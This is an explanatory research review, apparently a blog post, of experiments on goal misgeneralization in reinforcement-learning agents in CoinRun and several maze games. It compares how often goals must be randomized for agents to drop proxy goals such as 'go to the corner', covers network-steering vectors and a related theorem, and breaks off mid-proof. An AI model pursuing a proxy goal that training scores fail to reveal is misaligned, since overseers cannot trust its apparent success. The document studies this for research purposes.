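| Average distance over all levels | about 1% of the level | 10% of the level |

(The steps of 10% might apply only to the starting points of the ranges. In that case nearly every level would have a displaced coin, but the average distance over all levels would still be 10%.)

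So the second method moves the coin in about 33 times as many levels, but by a much shorter distance each time. An agent that runs right will still hit the coin in some of those levels. If it misses displaced coins about as often as Armstrong and colleagues' go-right script did, it would get no reward in roughly 30% of training levels, compared with 0.9% in the sweep. Missing the reward that often would give an agent a strong incentive to change its behavior, so it is not very surprising that these agents did.

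The agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level also fetched coins from the rest of it. This is more surprising because, unlike the agents in the 2% sweep, they had never seen coins there during training. If the widest test range runs from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, eight of its 11 positions never held a coin in their training. Their success at the beginning and in the middle of the level is better evidence that they were pursuing the coin than success in familiar places would be.

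How much this changed for the agent depends on what it sees. *Network Randomization* (2019), which tested a different training method in CoinRun, describes a view that is always centred on the agent. A coin on a ledge just ahead therefore looks much the same 30% of the way along the level as it does at 90%, apart from the end wall. This means that a coin in a new part of the level often appeared in a familiar part of the picture.

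### Widening the region in Maze

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region, which ranged from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares, and tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agents did better in the test as the training region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was, in the researchers' words, "quite large".

The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner and staying there no longer reliably earned the reward. The maze generator always leaves every second square open in both directions, so a 5 by 5 corner region has at least nine open squares. In all but the smallest mazes, the cheese was therefore on the corner square itself in at most one level in nine.

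The trained mice got the cheese in nearly every training episode, so they must have learned something better than "go to the corner", but it didn't have to be "go to the cheese". A mouse could head for the top right of the maze and start looking for cheese only when it got near that corner. In training this strategy would work almost as well as pursuing the cheese from the start, so a small spawn region would barely penalize it, even though it does penalize simply going to the corner.

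Mini and colleagues later examined 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, one for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares, but the size-5 network sometimes did.

The network trained with size 15 did much better. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, predicted that it would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. One of the researchers, who had just posted the curve from the original sweep, replied "Nice prediction!" The same researcher had also found a few videos in which this agent failed to go to the cheese.

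### How often did the size-5 agent get cheese from elsewhere?

Peli Grietzer wrote the post under discussion and did the statistical work on the size-5 network for Mini and colleagues. The network got the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes. An earlier analysis by the same team put the figure at 69.1%.

Both figures leave out the easy cases. Mini and colleagues began with 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square, where the cheese lay on the way to the corner and the mouse had no choice to make. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares, where it had been in training. Nearly half of the mazes went. If the mouse got the cheese in all of the discarded mazes, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%:

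(0.714 × 5,239 + 4,761) / 10,000 ≈ 0.85.

This agent missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. In some of those misses, it didn't reach the corner either. On unselected mazes, it got the cheese more than four fifths of the time, so a researcher who tested it only on those could conclude that it had nearly learned the intended goal.

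The misses followed a pattern. The farther the cheese was from the top right corner in a straight line, the less likely the mouse was to get it. This is one of the three distances that Mini and colleagues used to predict the outcome in each maze. The others are the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between them. The researchers left out one distance at a time to see how much each contributed:

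| Distance left out | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Cheese to the top right corner | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the corner matters most, and training had restricted this distance. The other two distances overlap heavily because cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line. Either can therefore partly substitute for the other when one is missing.

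Peli Grietzer is less sure about the straight-line distance from the decision square, because leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The evidence for the number of steps is better. The team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese.

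The decline with distance was also fairly smooth, and the mouse did not suddenly stop pursuing cheese beyond the edge of the 5 by 5 region. This is hard to reconcile with a mouse that strictly followed the two-stage strategy. Peli Grietzer notes that the decision square was almost always inside the region in training, although the team did not formally check this. In many test mazes it was outside. A mouse that ignored all cheese until it reached the top right would have failed in most of those mazes, but this one often turned off early and got the cheese. Its behavior was somewhere between the two-stage strategy and the intended goal.

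### Two pulls inside one network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the source of this mixed behavior inside the network. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without the cheese, and recorded the difference in its internal values at a layer about halfway through, which they called the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's values in 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect.

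They built a second vector for the corner by comparing an ordinary maze with an edited copy in which the mouse could reach a point farther up in the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When they added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each had its usual effect. The attractions to the cheese and to the corner therefore seem to be at least partly separate in the network, which would explain how training could strengthen one without removing the other.

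A related experiment shows how the corner affects the mouse's response to cheese. To measure how well they could steer the mouse to a chosen square by editing the 11 cheese-tracking channels, the researchers took the probabilities p₁ to pₜ that the network gave to each move along the direct route, and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

which is a kind of average probability per move. It comes to 1 if the mouse is certain to follow the route. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, it averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

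The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner. The edit raised its chance of reaching a square at every distance from that route, but the chance was low to begin with for distant squares. One would expect this if the mouse always had some tendency to head for the corner and a signal for cheese had to overcome it.

Researchers disagree about how to describe such an agent. Peli Grietzer leans towards seeing it as a collection of simple habits, each of which has more influence in situations like those where it earned reward. Another view is that the mouse has one consistent aim that values both the cheese and the corner, and values rewards less the longer they take to reach. In its simplest form, this aim would depend only on the number of steps to each, so a real effect of straight-line distance to the cheese would count against it, but that effect did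 not appear in the second batch of runs. Grietzer admits that a more elaborate version of the single aim might fit the data, such as one where the mouse gains a little value on every step it spends near the corner and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode.

Either way, the mouse trained with the cheese in a 5 by 5 region learned to pursue cheese but was still drawn to the corner.

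### Did a larger region remove the attraction to the corner?

Mini and colleagues repeated their statistical analysis for the networks trained with regions of size 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. At every size, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when it was farther from the corner and when it was more steps away. A greater straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square lowered the mouse's chance of getting it for nine of the 13 networks, made no difference for three and slightly raised it for one.

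The corner therefore still had some influence even at size 15. The analysis can't show how quickly that influence weakened, because it describes which mazes the mouse failed in, not how many. Mini and colleagues also warn against reading much into the size of such coefficients. There was only one network per region size, so some of the differences between the coefficients may come from the random seed alone. A member of their team retrained some maze networks, which behaved much like the originals, so the general pattern is unlikely to be a fluke.

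The result at size 15 is more striking because many mazes are smaller than the region. In those mazes the cheese can be anywhere, as one of the researchers pointed out in the discussion of Peli Grietzer's post. The mazes come in 12 sizes, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 in steps of two. If all sizes are equally common, the 15 by 15 region covered the whole maze in 58% of the training levels (seven of the 12 sizes). Even the size-5 agent's region did so in 17% (two of the 12).

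Both agents trained with a large randomized fraction, if we count the mazes in which the cheese could appear anywhere. A randomized fraction of 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but with 17% in Maze, the agent still missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had a choice.

One possible reason is that these fully randomized mazes were all small. The agent can see how big a maze is, so it could learn to search for cheese in small mazes and head for the top right in large ones, and training would do little to discourage this. A CoinRun agent in the 2% sweep had no such clue, because a level with a moved coin looked like any other until the coin came into view. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. One test would be to train two groups of agents with fully random cheese in 17% of mazes. For one group, the random cheese would appear only in the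 smallest mazes, and for the other, in mazes of every size.

### Why did CoinRun agents need less variation?

The two experiments differed in much more than the game, which makes it hard to say why one agent generalized so much better:

| | CoinRun | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | V-MPO | PPO |
| Memory | Yes | No |
| Training levels | About 100 million | 100,000 |
| Training runs for each region | 10 | 1 |
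| What the agent sees | The area around it | The whole maze |
| Proxy goal when the object never moved | Move right | Go to the top right corner |

The last row may matter most. Langosco and colleagues call moving right a directional proxy and going to the corner a location proxy. The difference affects how well a half-learned goal works in the test. Suppose that agents in both games learn to follow the old proxy until they are near the goal object and then fetch it. In CoinRun, an agent that starts at the left and runs right will come close to the coin wherever it is, so it would fetch the coin and pass the test. In Maze, a mouse that heads for the top right may never come near the cheese. Because the maze has no loops, a mouse that has passed the turning to the cheese has to go all the way back to that turning.

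On this account, the CoinRun agents might not have learned the intended goal any better than the mouse did. Their incomplete version of it happened to work in every test level. Shah and colleagues always started the agent at the left-hand end, so the coin was never behind it at the start. Starting the agent in the middle, with the coin to its left, would separate the two possibilities, because an agent pursuing the coin should turn round, while one that runs right until it meets a coin should leave it behind. For a fair test, the coin would need to be in view at the start, or the agent would have no information about where to go. No published study seems to have tried this.

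The agents' views of the game could also explain the difference. In Maze, the picture shows the whole level, so cheese in a new part of the maze also tends to be in a new part of the picture. The network's early layers detect the same patterns everywhere, so they can detect cheese in unfamiliar places, as the 11 channels do. But its final layers have separate connections for each part of the picture, and cheese in the top right gives those connections little training in turning a signal from the bottom left into the correct move. This is less of a problem for a CoinRun agent, because it sees coins from nearby wherever they are in the level. Training a mouse with a view centred on itself could test this idea, although the mouse would also lose sight of distant cheese.

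Memory seems less likely to be the main cause. It could help a CoinRun agent return to a coin that it had run past and could no longer see, but a mouse can always see the cheese, so it has less need for memory. When the coin never moved, Shah and colleagues found goal misgeneralization even with memory, V-MPO and a much larger number of levels. Any of the three might still have helped the agents make better use of varied coin positions. To test this, researchers would have to train PPO agents without memory on coins placed in the last fifth of CoinRun levels, or V-MPO agents with memory on cheese placed in a 5 by 5 region in Maze, and neither experiment appears to exist.

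Some readers suspected that the maze network was too weak to learn a better strategy. The researchers replied that a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training, so the original had more capacity than it needed for that. A reader proposed trying DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of how its environment works, and offered even odds that it would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. One of the researchers said that more than 90% would be somewhat surprising and more than 99% very surprising. In that discussion, neither reported running the test.

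Part of the gap may also come from how the two teams measured success. Shah and colleagues averaged the reward over all test levels, including those where the coin was directly in the agent's path. The 71.4% for the mouse covers only mazes where it had to choose, and its rate on unselected mazes could be as high as 85%. A fairer comparison would test CoinRun agents only on levels where an agent running right would miss the coin. They would probably score somewhat lower on those levels, but this is unlikely to close the gap completely, since agents that ignored the coin had a low average even over all levels.

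### Many places close together or a few far apart?

Widening a spawn region lets the goal object appear in more places and farther from its usual position. Neither experiment separates these two changes, so neither shows whether the maze agents improved because they saw cheese on more squares or because they saw it farther from the corner.

A reader of Peli Grietzer's post suggested testing this by letting the cheese appear on 25 squares, or fewer, scattered over the whole maze, instead of on the 25 squares of a 5 by 5 region in the top right corner. There would be no more possible positions than before, but the mouse would often have to go somewhere other than the top right to reach the cheese. The reader expected an agent trained this way to get the cheese nearly always. The researcher who replied was sceptical that most small changes to training would produce a pure cheese-finder, but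 thought this one had a good chance of getting closer.

The same reader proposed a second version with two regions, one in the top right corner and one in the bottom right. Each could be 4 by 4, for a total of 32 squares, fewer than the 36 in a single 6 by 6 region. The reader predicted that an agent trained this way would do better than one trained on the 6 by 6 region. It is less clear what the agent would do when it failed, but the researcher's first guess was that it would follow some path far to the right and end up either high or low in the maze.

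If the reader is right, a few distant positions prevent proxy goals better than many nearby ones. That would fit the CoinRun sweep, where the coin moved in only 2% of levels but could land anywhere. It would also mean that the size of the spawn region poorly predicts how well an agent will generalize, because a large region might still almost never require the mouse to turn away from the corner.

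## Which fractions were enough when researchers tested from 0.001% to 10%?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal required different behavior. In two of the games, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until this share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough to stop them. So CoinRun's 2% doesn't apply to other games, even quite simple ones.

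### Three maze games

All three games take place on a 13 by 13 grid. A program makes each square a wall with 25% probability, then puts the mouse and the other objects on free squares. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps. These mazes have loops and open areas, unlike those in the 2022 Maze experiments, and the walls sometimes cut the mouse off from its goal.

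| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese on any free square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together on a random square | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

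In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer get the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse that goes to the corner first can still use the rest of its 128 steps to look for the cheese.

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, which uses up a key, but nothing for collecting keys. When there are only 3 keys for 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests, because every key is worth fetching. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-valuing agent makes long detours for keys it will never use.

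Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, so a 30-step detour reduces it by only about 3%. An agent that scores very low must therefore be leaving chests unopened when time runs out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this game fits their definitions less well than the other two. In some 10-key levels, all the keys lie on the way to the chests, so collecting them doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

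### Mixing in the rare levels

Each game has one generator for non-distinguishing levels and one for distinguishing levels. The share of training levels that comes from the second generator is called α (alpha), so

training levels = (1 − α) × non-distinguishing + α × distinguishing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested nine values of α from 0.001% to 10%, each about three times the one before. They also tested 0%, to see what happens without correction, and 100%, to see how well an agent can do.

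In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse can't reach the cheese in about 7% of the second generator's levels, so those levels can't correct the agent. About 18% of the first generator's levels are unsolvable, because it takes fewer walls to close off a corner. At an α of 10%, distinguishing levels make up about 11% of the levels the mouse can solve, so the unsolvable levels hardly affect the result.

The agents learned by domain randomization, training on new levels drawn from the same mixture throughout. Each round of PPO used 256 levels for 128 steps each. In the two cheese games, training lasted 200 million steps, or about 1.56 million levels. With α at 0.001%, only about 16 of those would be distinguishing levels, compared with about 15,600 at 1% and 156,000 at 10%. Keys and Chests had twice as many steps and therefore twice as many levels.

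For each value of α, the researchers trained eight agents in Cheese in the Corner, three in Cheese on a Dish and five in Keys and Chests. Each run took 40 to 60 minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip, while a CoinRun run took about 30 hours on an older chip, so it was practical to test many more fractions.

They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, for 512 steps per level, enough for at least four episodes. They scored each agent by its average return. In the cheese games, this is close to the share of episodes in which the mouse got the cheese, since a mouse that takes 20 steps to reach it still earns 0.98. No agent can average 1, because some test levels are unsolvable. In Cheese in the Corner, the highest possible average is about 0.92.

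### How much was enough?

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents showed goal misgeneralization until the fraction α reached around 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, they generalized well from 1% upwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when α is small enough, and in their experiments it could still occur at several per cent.

These figures are approximate, because the researchers read them from curves of average return without setting a pass mark, and the fractions they tested are far apart. The next fraction tested below 10% was 3%, so the threshold for Cheese in the Corner could be anywhere between the two. For Cheese on a Dish, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 1%. Cheese in the Corner might therefore need anywhere from three to more than 30 times as many distinguishing levels as Cheese on a Dish.

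### Were the agents pursuing the proxy or just playing badly?

A low score on the distinguishing levels could also mean that the agent was bad at mazes. To check this, the researchers also tested every agent on 256 non-distinguishing levels. In both cheese games, the agents did well on these levels at every α.

The researchers also scored the agents on the distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they never rewarded in training. The mouse got a point for reaching the corner in one game and the dish in the other. Agents that scored low on the intended goal scored high on the proxy, and the two scores moved in opposite directions as α rose.

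This evidence is strongest for Cheese on a Dish. Reaching either object ends the episode, so if an episode ends early, the mouse has chosen one object over the other. A mouse that reaches the dish has also shown that it can find its way to a random square.

In Cheese in the Corner, the check shows that the mouse could reach the corner, but not that it could have reached the cheese. If the cheese is always in the top left during training, the mouse practises going up and left, and goes down or right only to get round a wall. It might be unable to reach cheese in the bottom right even if it tried, so some of these failures might reflect a lack of skill rather than goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it.

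This could also help explain why the two cheese games needed different fractions. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse learns to reach any part of the maze from the ordinary levels, so it only needs the rare levels to learn which object to go for. In Cheese in the Corner, it also needs the rare levels to learn the routes.

The check for proxy goals is weakest in Keys and Chests, where the researchers could not define a simple proxy score and instead measured how many keys the mouse carried on average. The test levels have at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse values keys too much. But a mouse that was bad at finding scarce chests would also accumulate keys. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did poorly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, which shows that an unfamiliar mix of objects can hurt an agent's play. Some of the low scores at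 small values of α may have the same cause.

### Blind spots behind a good average

Abdel Sadek and colleagues drew heat maps for Cheese in the Corner to show where the cheese was when the mouse missed it, which an average over many levels doesn't show. For the first of the eight agents at each α, they kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and put the cheese on each of the other 122 free squares in turn. Each square's color shows the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

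As α rose, agents reached the cheese on a larger share of the squares. But the maps, which also cover agents trained with adversarially chosen levels, show what the researchers call "blind spots", cheese positions where an agent still fails.

Blind spots are easy to miss in the main results. Suppose an agent always fails when the cheese is on one of 6 particular squares out of 122. It still succeeds on the other 95% of squares, and its average return falls from about 0.92 to 0.87. If the other seven agents have no blind spots, the average for all eight falls by less than 0.01, so on the curve this agent would seem to have none either.

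Each map shows one agent in one maze, so we can't judge from it how common blind spots are. Some squares may also be walled off from the mouse. The map for the agent trained at 100% can help identify these, because a square where that agent also fails may be unreachable.

### What if the rare levels keep the cheese near the corner?

In the main experiment, the cheese could be anywhere in the rare distinguishing levels. A designer who doesn't know what the proxy is might move the cheese only a little. The researchers simulated this by limiting the cheese in those levels to a region of c by c squares in the top left corner, then testing the agents with the cheese anywhere. With c = 1 the cheese never leaves the corner, and with c = 13 it can be anywhere, as before.

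Agents trained by domain randomization scored low at every c, so the experiment couldn't have detected an effect of region size. The values of α were 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, all well below the about 10% that this game needs even when the cheese can be anywhere (c = 13). Because agents already failed at c = 13, smaller regions had little room to lower their scores. Each setting also had only one agent, except at α = 0.3%, where there were three.

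A more informative test would use an α of 10% and reduce c from 13 until the agents began to fail. No one appears to have published this test. The closest is the 2022 Maze experiment, where the cheese was limited to a corner region in every level, equivalent to an α of 100%, and a 5 by 5 region was still too small. If that result carries over to these mazes, using such levels for only 10% of training is unlikely to work better.

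### Why 10% here and 2% in CoinRun?

The 2% figure for CoinRun and the 10% figure for Cheese in the Corner are based on different standards, so they don't show that Cheese in the Corner needs five times as much randomization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% "prevents goal misgeneralization" in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues reported only a great improvement. CoinRun might need more than 2% to meet the standard used for the mazes, and Cheese in the Corner might need less than 10% to meet the one used for CoinRun.

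The experiments also differed in other ways:

| | CoinRun | Maze games |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Platform game with 15 actions | Grid maze with 4 moves |
| What the agent sees | A color picture of the area around it | The whole level as a grid of yes-or-no values, with separate layers for walls, mouse and objects |
| Network | IMPALA design without memory | IMPALA design without memory |
| Steps per round of PPO | 16,384 | 32,768 |
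| Supply of levels | 100,000, each played about 20 times | 1.56 million or more, each used for one round |
| Smallest fraction tested above zero | 2% | 0.001% |
| Measure of failure | How often the agent reaches the end without the coin | Low average return on distinguishing levels |

Agents in two of the three games seem to have needed more distinguishing levels than CoinRun agents, even though the goal should be easier to detect in the mazes. The networks are similar, but their input is very different. A CoinRun agent has to learn to recognize a coin against changing scenery, while in the mazes the cheese has a layer of its own.

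The number of corrections doesn't explain this either. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained at 3% would have had about 47,000 distinguishing levels, or nearly eight per round of PPO, compared with about 2,000 levels and three episodes per round in CoinRun at 2%. The researchers report that even 47,000 levels were too few.

Accidental successes widen the gap. With them, a CoinRun agent that runs right misses the reward in only about 0.9% of training levels at a randomized fraction (α) of 2%. A mouse that heads for the corner passes over far fewer of the possible goal positions. It needs about 12 steps from a random starting square, and the maze has about 127 free squares, so it would run into the cheese in roughly one in ten randomized levels. At an α of 10%, it would miss a reward it could have had in about 8% of training levels.

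For Cheese on a Dish, the same estimate gives about 0.9% at an α of 1%, almost exactly the CoinRun figure. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that the comparison between the two environments depends on which levels are counted. CoinRun used twice as much randomization if we count all levels with a moved goal, but about the same amount if we count only levels that penalize an agent for following the proxy.

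Researchers could remove some of these differences. *jaxgmg*, a public code library that includes the three maze games, can also generate mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, the method used in the 2022 Maze experiments. Repeating the sweep on those mazes would show whether loops and open areas affect the fraction needed. Making the CoinRun results comparable would be harder, because researchers would have to test the missing fractions below 2% and score the agents in the same way.

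### A 2026 study of the same game without walls

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) varied α in a simpler version of Cheese in the Corner, where the mouse moves around an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. The mouse and cheese can be placed in only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the researchers could calculate an agent's expected return exactly instead of estimating it from test levels. They used the same kind of network but trained it without a critic, using REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO.

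The researchers tracked how the agents' behavior changed during training, but did not look for the smallest α (the fraction of episodes with a randomly placed goal) that works. The behavior tended to change in sudden steps with long plateaus between them. In one run with α at about 67%, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but passed through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third phase, it went straight to the cheese.

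Even with the cheese moved in two thirds of episodes, the agent went through a period of pursuing something close to the proxy, although the proxy did not earn a high reward. A mouse that moves only up and left can reach a randomly placed cheese in about 29% of cases (4,235 of the 14,520 combinations). In the second phase, it could get the cheese in at most about 53% of training episodes, compared with 100% for a mouse that went straight to the cheese.

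Elliott and colleagues explain the phases as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Regret is the best possible return minus the agent's return. Their measure of complexity depends, roughly, on how precisely the network's weights have to be set to produce a given behavior. For an idealized learner that weighs up all possible settings of the network, they show that a simple policy with higher regret can win at first, and that a more complex one with lower regret takes over after about n* episodes, where

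n* / log n* = (extra complexity of the better policy) / (extra regret of the simpler policy).

If the two policies do equally well when the cheese is in the corner, the simpler one has extra regret only in the other levels, so its average extra regret is proportional to α. Cutting α tenfold, with everything else unchanged, would then make n* slightly more than ten times as large. On this account, the minimum fraction for a game depends on how long training runs, so an α of 1% might fail after 200 million steps but succeed in a much longer run.

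The experiments support part of this account, since estimated complexity rose sharply whenever regret fell. But the formula describes the idealized learner, and Elliott and colleagues say its exact relationship to ordinary training is still unknown. The formula can't yet predict whether Cheese in the Corner needs 3% or 10%.

No other 2026 study appears to have varied α in mazes like these. Brown and Young also used small mazes, but changed which objects the agents trained on and in what order. When they trained an agent to reach one object and then another, it still preferred the first object's features after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. An agent that has already learned to go to the corner might likewise need more of the rare levels than one that sees them from the start. A sweep of α can't test this, because it mixes those levels in from the start.

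## Why can so few levels be enough?

A few levels can be enough because ordinary levels reward the intended goal and the proxy equally, so training on them doesn't favor the proxy. Only levels that separate the two goals favor one of them, and they always favor the intended goal. Whether this small, consistent pressure changes the agent depends on how often those levels appear and on what else is changing the network at the time.

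### What happens when the agent misses a coin

How strongly PPO corrects a miss depends on what its critic expected. Consider a CoinRun agent that is already good at running right, with the coin at a random spot in 2% of levels. Count the coin as a reward of 1 and ignore deaths. The agent gets every coin at the end of a level, and suppose it gets 59% of the others by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent did. Its average reward is then

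0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.59 = 0.9918.

A critic that ignores the coin, like the one Langosco and colleagues found in their agent, would expect a reward of about 0.99 in every level. In an ordinary level, the agent gets 0.008 more than expected, so PPO changes very little. When the agent runs past a coin, it gets 0.99 less than expected, and PPO lowers the probability of the moves that took it past the coin.

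The critic may later learn that a moved coin is harder to get, and lower its estimate for those levels to 0.59. A miss is then 0.59 worse than expected and a hit is 0.41 better, so PPO also strengthens the moves that led to the coin. Both before and after the critic adjusts, a hit and a miss differ by one full reward. Making these levels rarer therefore reduces the number of corrections but not their size.

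Ordinary levels influence the agent much more before it is competent. At that stage it often dies, and each success strengthens the moves before it, which in CoinRun are mostly moves to the right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy more easily if it uses simpler features than the intended goal or is "denser", meaning that the agent makes progress on it more often. An agent can move right at almost every step but touch the coin only once. So it will probably learn to run right first, and training on the rare levels then has to change a habit that already works.

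### Comparing the two pressures

Brown and Young model an agent's preferences with a few hidden numbers. In their simulated training, the numbers move in whichever direction would increase the reward. Brown and Young did not apply the method to a mixture of ordinary and rare levels, but a version with two numbers shows how the pressures from the two kinds of level compare.

Let a be the strength of the agent's attraction to the end of the level, and b the strength of its attraction to the coin. In ordinary levels the two attractions add up. In distinguishing levels they work against each other. If s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a strength into a probability, the average reward is

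(1 − α) × s(a + b) + α × s(b − a).

Write p for the agent's chance of getting the coin in ordinary levels and q for its chance in distinguishing levels. Some calculus gives the pressure on each number:

pressure on b = (1 − α) × p(1 − p) + α × q(1 − q)

pressure on a = (1 − α) × p(1 − p) − α × q(1 − q).

Ordinary levels raise a and b equally, so only the distinguishing levels change the difference between them. They shift it in favor of the coin at a rate of 2α × q(1 − q).

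The pressure from ordinary levels also fades as the agent improves, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. If α is 2% and q is 50%, the distinguishing levels contribute 0.005. When the agent succeeds in 99% of ordinary levels, those levels contribute 0.0097, and its attraction to the end is still growing. When it succeeds in 99.9% of them, they contribute about 0.001, and the attraction weakens. The turning point comes when the agent fails in about one ordinary level in 200. If α is 0.1% instead, the turning point comes when it fails in one in 4,000.

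A real network has millions of parameters and learns about positions and coins at different speeds, so the model can't predict a threshold for any game. It does show why competence matters, and why the agent learns almost nothing from the distinguishing levels if q is close to zero.

### The agent has to find the coin and see it

If an agent never reaches a moved coin, all its attempts earn zero reward, so PPO can't reinforce better attempts over worse ones. In the two-number model, lowering q from 50% to 0.1% makes the corrective pressure about 250 times weaker.

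Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they chose training levels on which agents got low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the chosen levels were mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. The agents failed even on ordinary levels. The researchers suspect that the agents got no reward in the chosen levels and so had nothing to learn from.

Reaching the goal by accident is common in CoinRun but rarer in Cheese in the Corner. In Keys and Chests, a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance when there are few chests. PPO can also make accidents rarer by making an agent's moves less varied. To counter this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a small bonus for varying their moves, and made it ten times larger in Keys and Chests.

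The reward must also affect the right moves. With the researchers' settings, a surprise counts about 5% less towards a move for each step between them. If a mouse turns the wrong way and finds an empty corner 12 steps later, about 53% of the correction reaches the turn (0.949^12). If it finds the corner 50 steps later, about 7% of the correction does. More of the correction can reach earlier moves once the critic predicts less reward as soon as the mouse turns away from the cheese.

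The network also has to be able to detect the object. Suppose a goal lies to the right in 98% of levels and to the left in 2%, the agent can't see which, and it has time to try only one side. Always going right earns 0.98 on average, and training can't improve on that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this unavoidable loss irreducible regret. It is zero in their mazes, where the agent sees the whole level, but a CoinRun agent may have to choose a route before it can see the coin.

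An agent may also fail to learn about an object it can see. Brown and Young trained agents on one goal object and then on another. When the two objects shared a shape or color, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a network that already succeeds using one feature has little error left to learn other features from. Something similar may happen to a CoinRun agent that earns 99% of the reward by running right. But Brown and Young trained their agents in two separate stages, so their result doesn't show how strong the effect is when rare levels appear throughout training.

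### A loss of less than 1%

At a randomized fraction of 2%, ignoring the coin costs the agent

0.02 × (1 − 0.59) = 0.0082,

or about 0.8% of its average return. That is the most it could gain by switching to the coin. If an agent that pursued coins got only 90% of the moved ones, because some are hard to reach, the gain would be 0.02 × (0.90 − 0.59), or about 0.6%.

A researcher watching the training scores could easily miss that the agent ignores moved coins. In a round of about 160 episodes, it would lose only one or two coins this way. If it also dies in 5% of levels, chance alone would typically change the number of coins it gets by almost three from one round to the next. Averaging over hundreds of rounds would remove most of this noise, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the agent was getting 94% of the coins instead of 95% because it ignored moved coins or because it died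 slightly more often.

Training can correct the loss even if the drop in the average is undetectable, because PPO learns from individual episodes. If the agent never changed, it would run past the coin in about 16,400 of the roughly 40,000 training episodes with a moved coin. Each miss makes the agent slightly less likely to ignore the coin. Random errors in ordinary levels also change the network, but in different directions from episode to episode, so those changes partly cancel out.

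An agent that loses 0.8% of its return may therefore still be correcting its goal, or it may have stopped improving, and its score at a single moment isn't enough to tell which.

### What Theorem 1 proves

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can score almost perfectly in training and still pursue the proxy. Their Theorem 1 assumes that every return lies between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy (a complete way of playing) whose average return is within ε (epsilon) of the best possible. After training, the agent plays a new mixture of levels, and a share β (beta) of them are distinguishing. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is perfect at the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible return on the intended goal.

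By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best in training is perfect at the proxy goal in the new mixture and falls short of the best intended return there by more than β × C.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy can behave differently in every level because it observes which level it is in. In each distinguishing level, it follows the proxy perfectly but in a way that loses more than C on the intended goal, which is possible by the definition of these levels. In all other levels, it can follow the proxy in any perfect way, since by definition this is also perfect for the intended goal.

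Now compare this policy with the best one in training. Let B be the best average return in the non-distinguishing levels. Both policies earn B there. In the distinguishing levels, the proxy policy earns at least 0 and the best policy at most 1, so

return of the proxy policy ≥ (1 − α) × B

best return ≤ (1 − α) × B + α.

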